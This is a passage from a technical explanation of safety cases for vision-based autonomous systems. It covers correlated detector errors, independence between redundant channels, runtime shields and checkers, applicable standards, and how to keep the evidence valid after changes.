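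Lasting mistakes also make accidents more likely. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet reads the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Suppose half of all trips take place in each kind of light, and five wrong headings in a row cause an accident. A table that pools bright and dark images gives an error rate of 27.4% and a 1 in 640 chance of five errors in a row. With a separate table for each kind of light, the chance is about 1 in 48 in the dark and almost zero in bright light. The average is 1 in 96, so the pooled table understates the risk by a factor of almost seven.

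Watson and colleagues therefore build a model for each condition and join the models into sequences, such as a bright stretch followed by a dark one. The total risk is the chance that the aircraft fails in the first stretch plus the chance that it gets through the first and then fails in the second, starting from where it ended the first. They also give rules for bounding the risk when nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance.

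This handles causes that an engineer has thought of and can label. Other causes are specific to a single object. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) shows a distant car that a detector loses for three consecutive steps, probably because black surfaces absorb the laser light. Its tracking method gives each object a hidden variable for whether the detector can currently see it, and updates that variable at each step. A risk model could include the same variable, which would double the number of states.

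A long run of misses can be far more likely when the misses are not independent. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car's tracking program stops tracking a stationary car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If each image had an independent 10% chance of a miss, the probability of fourteen in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴. But if the detector misses one stationary car in 10,000 in every image, the probability is at least 10⁻⁴. *The missing link* (2021) therefore requires the safety case to give an explicit formula linking the error rate per image to the rate of dangerous sequences, and allows a different formula for each set of conditions.

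### When both safeguards fail on the same image

The same problem arises between a detector and its checker. Suppose the detector is wrong in 1 image in 100, and the checker passes 1 in 1,000 randomly generated wrong reports in testing. Multiplying these rates gives 1 undetected error in 100,000 images, but this is correct only if the errors are independent. If the checker passes 5% of the detector's real errors, the rate is 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000 images, which is 50 times higher.

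The correct multiplier is the share of the detector's own errors that the checker accepts. Roßbach and Leuschel measured this share for the sign checker, though in artificial images. To show that the checker accepts fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these errors, a team must test it on about 3,000 of them and see none accepted. A detector that is wrong in 1 image in 100 produces that many errors in 300,000 labelled images, and a more accurate detector would require more images.

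A camera-based checker will probably share some of the detector's errors, because both use the same image. For example, both may mistake two parallel bars on a wall for a signal. A checker with a different sensor avoids errors that come from the image, but it may still share errors caused by an outdated map or a wrongly set clock.

### Arguing that two channels are independent

Gleirscher and colleagues make a detailed argument for independence between the two channels of their obstacle detector. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does, so it misses an obstacle only if both channels miss it.

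Their argument covers shared causes of failure one at a time. The channels have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and do not communicate with each other, so hardware faults should not spread between them. Fog, snow and sandstorms affect both cameras, but at least one channel is expected to detect that its images contain no shapes or only noise, and the train then makes an emergency stop.

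The two programs might still judge images in a similar way. To test for this, the paper proposes running both on the same images and using an algorithm to find the pixels essential to each result. A chi-squared test, a standard test for a relationship between two variables, then checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the team retrains the network or changes its structure.

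This test doesn't establish that the two channels fail independently. Two programs can rely on different pixels and still both miss a person in dark clothing against a dark background. Two good detectors should also both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so a good pair may fail the test. Counting how often both channels miss the same obstacle would be more direct. If each misses 4%, we would expect about 16 shared misses in 10,000 obstacle images if the failures were independent, and 60 would be clear evidence of a common cause. The treatment of fog also has a gap, since a light mist can hide a distant person without making the image look blank.

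The calculation depends on the two channels failing independently. With a miss rate of 4% per channel, the module then misses 0.16% of obstacles. At two encounters a day, this is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ misses per hour by the paper's formula, although the paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵. The paper's design combines three such modules and brakes the train unless all three agree that the track is clear. If the modules are also independent of each other, the rate falls to 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, almost 300 times better than the target. The paper concludes that a camera-only detector could already qualify on freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h.

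Suppose, however, that 1% of one module's misses have a cause that makes all three modules miss. The rate is then at least 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 13 times the target. To meet the target, no more than about 1 in 1,300 of a module's misses may be shared by all three. Demonstrating this takes about 4,000 misses by one module, none of them shared by both of the others. A module that misses 0.16% of obstacles needs 2.5 million encounters to produce that many misses, the same number of encounters that a direct test of the whole system needs. Dividing a detector into channels can make it much safer, but it reduces the testing needed to prove that safety only if engineers have another reason to believe that the channels fail separately.

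Gleirscher and colleagues also describe how to search for kinds of obstacle the network always misses. They group the images the network recognises into classes and calculate how many random obstacle images a test needs to include every class at least once. They then add a hypothetical class of unrecognised obstacles and extend the test until it would very probably have included that class too. This follows the 3/n rule, so a class that makes up 1 in 10,000 obstacles takes about 30,000 images to find. The image collection must also contain such obstacles in realistic proportions.

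### The parts of a safety case

A safety case supplies the other reasons. Jackson and colleagues describe it as a chain in which each link needs its own justification, by proof where possible and otherwise by expert inspection. They compare it to the argument that a skyscraper is safe, which relies on structural calculations because nobody can test whether the building will fall down. They concede that such an argument lacks the scientific basis of statistical testing, but it lets engineers use what they know about the design and concentrate their tests on its weakest points.

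For a system with a shield and a checker, the argument needs at least five claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model is valid: it contains every relevant danger, and its assumptions hold | Hazard analysis, brake measurements, comparison of the map with the track | A missing object or event, such as the brake shoes in the reduced yard models |
| The shield is correct: it blocks every action that the model classes as unsafe | Proof or exhaustive check, plus tests of the installed program | The proof covers the method but not the code on the vehicle |
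| The checker is correct: it follows its specification, and the specification excludes dangerous errors | Code proof, share of the detector's errors it accepts, share of correct reports it refuses in each class | The code follows a specification that a wrong image can also meet |
| The interface is correct: the shield responds safely to every accepted, refused, missing or outdated report | Model checking with an event for each of these cases, and runs of the complete system | The team tests each safeguard only on its own |
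| The sensors and the fallback action are sound | Hardware failure rates, separate power supplies, brake tests in bad conditions | One cause disables several parts, or the fallback is itself dangerous |

The locomotive failed at the fourth claim, because the shield's rule did not cover a refused stop report after an accepted permission.

The team must also add up the risk from every way an accident can happen. Suppose a locomotive approaches two stop signals an hour, the detector misreads one in 1,000 as permission to proceed, and the checker accepts one in 10,000 of those errors. These dangerous errors, which the locomotive's shield would not catch, would occur at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, twice the SIL 3 limit. Missed signals and brake failures would add to that rate.

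The sum should also include doubts about the argument. If there is a 1% chance that the map is wrong somewhere on the route, and such an error would cause an accident every 10,000 hours, the possible map error adds 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour to the estimate. This is ten times the limit, so rechecking the map may reduce the risk more than another proof about the shield.

### What the standards accept

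Most of the relevant standards predate the combination of a shield and a certificate checker. The table shows what a developer can use from each.

| Document | Subject | Relevance for a runtime safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| EN 50129 (2018) | Railway signalling electronics | Accepts redundancy as protection against random hardware faults, but not against the systematic errors of a trained network |
| EN 50716 (2023) | Railway software, successor to EN 50128 | Highly recommends formal methods, which suit the code of a shield or checker |
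| ANSI/UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Autonomous products of all kinds | Allows a safety case to include errors that remain after training; sets no numerical targets |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Road vehicles: dangers that arise without any fault, such as a misread image | A monitor can be one of the measures against such dangers, with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Road vehicles that contain AI | Covers the safety argument for the AI component, including protective architecture and monitoring in service |
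| ASTM F3269 (2021) | Aircraft functions too complex to verify fully | Describes a monitor that switches to a trusted fallback |
| EASA concept paper (second issue, 2024) | Machine learning in aviation; guidance, not law | Lists output monitoring with a conventional backup as a way to reduce the remaining risk |

The entry for EN 50129 matters most for a train. Gleirscher and colleagues explain that a developer cannot use this standard to argue that two neural networks protect each other as two relays would. The railway standards contain no method for judging a function whose behaviour is learned. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore propose assessing the obstacle detector under UL 4600 and the rest of the train under the railway standards.

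Railway software standards are better suited to the safeguards than to the AI components, and a shield or checker whose code has been proved correct fits established practice under EN 50716. But that proof does not show how often the checker rejects a real stop signal.

The most developed descriptions of the architecture come from aviation. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu base a design for a taxiing aircraft on ASTM F3269. A monitor watches the network's output and other aircraft signals, typically once or ten times a second. One of its rules raises an alarm if a large heading error persists for about ten seconds, so it ignores brief errors that the controller can correct. After an alarm, a switch replaces the network's output with a simpler estimate, or the aircraft stops and contacts a remote operator. One test case is dirt or an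 insect on the camera lens. The paper leaves developing a version suitable for certification to future work.

### Safeguards already in service

Automatic ground-collision avoidance has protected US Air Force F-16 fighters since 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. When there is almost no time left to avoid the ground, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Because it acts so late, it seldom interferes with deliberate low flying. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a turn over Arizona, and the Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots.

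Railways have a similar safeguard in the European Train Control System. Its onboard computer compares the train's speed with the permitted speed and applies the brakes if necessary. The system was in use on the train that ran too fast through the points at La Milesse.

Both systems show that a simple program can safely overrule a human, as long as its map is right. Neither depends on a neural network to determine its position or detect what is in front of it, so their record supports using shields but not the assumption that perception is perfect.

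The track-path checker by CLEARSY and the International Union of Railways is a closer match for the shunting locomotive because it tests the output of a neural network. An assessor would need to know its refusal rate and the share of the network's errors it accepts in order to judge it.

### Keeping the argument valid

Service logs give a much earlier warning than accidents do. Suppose a fleet's shields intervene 20 times per 1,000 hours on average. Chance alone would raise that number to 40 in less than one in 10,000 such periods, so a rise that large very likely reflects a real change. Over the same 1,000 hours, an accident rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour could increase a hundredfold without causing an accident.

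Each log entry should contain the picture, the network's report, the checker's verdict, the action proposed and the action carried out. Someone then has to establish what was really in the scene. Without this step, fewer interventions could mean either that the network has improved or that the checker has started to accept the network's errors. Accepted reports also need spot checks, because a false acceptance triggers no alarm.

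Jackson and colleagues object that any change to the code invalidates the test statistics. This objection applies only partly to a system with safeguards, because some of the evidence doesn't depend on the component that changed.

| Change | Evidence that remains valid | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Proofs of the shield and the checker | Confusion matrix, the checker's acceptance and refusal rates, calculated system risk, runs of the complete system |
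| New or moved signal | Proof of the checker | Map, shield table, model checks that involve this signal |
| New camera | Proof of the shield | All perception error rates and the checker's tolerances |
| Different brakes or heavier load | Error rates of the network in each state | Braking measurements, shield table, calculated system risk |

Retraining the network can change the checker's rates, which are easy to overlook. A network that finds more signs may also draw its boxes less accurately, and the unchanged checker may then refuse more stop signals. The retrained network should therefore run beside the old one for a while, with its output recorded but not used.

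Engineers write each of Lecomte and Germain's rules once and can rerun it whenever the map data change. The program that applies the rules is already approved under EN 50128 as a verification tool for software up to SIL 4. A visit to the track is still necessary.

The old error rates may not still apply if the locomotive moves to another yard. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose a way to quantify this uncertainty. They first use data from the original surroundings to estimate an interval for each error rate, and a model checker calculates the highest risk for any rates within these intervals. They then collect data in the new surroundings and calculate the probability that the new rates lie within the old intervals.

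Suppose the original analysis covers detection rates from 93% to 97%, and the network detects 190 of 200 signals in the new yard. If all rates were equally plausible beforehand, the true rate has about an 80% chance of being in that range, so the calculated risk limit holds in the new yard with about 80% confidence. With 1,900 detections out of 2,000, the confidence would be above 99.9%. With only 170 out of 200, the confidence would be close to zero, and the engineers would have to redo the analysis with the new data.

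Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial route-following task and on a simulated car climbing out of a valley. They report that it reliably distinguished familiar surroundings from changed ones. The method uses data that engineers have collected and labelled beforehand, so it can support a decision to open a new yard, but it cannot detect while a locomotive is moving that fog has just made its error rates out of date.
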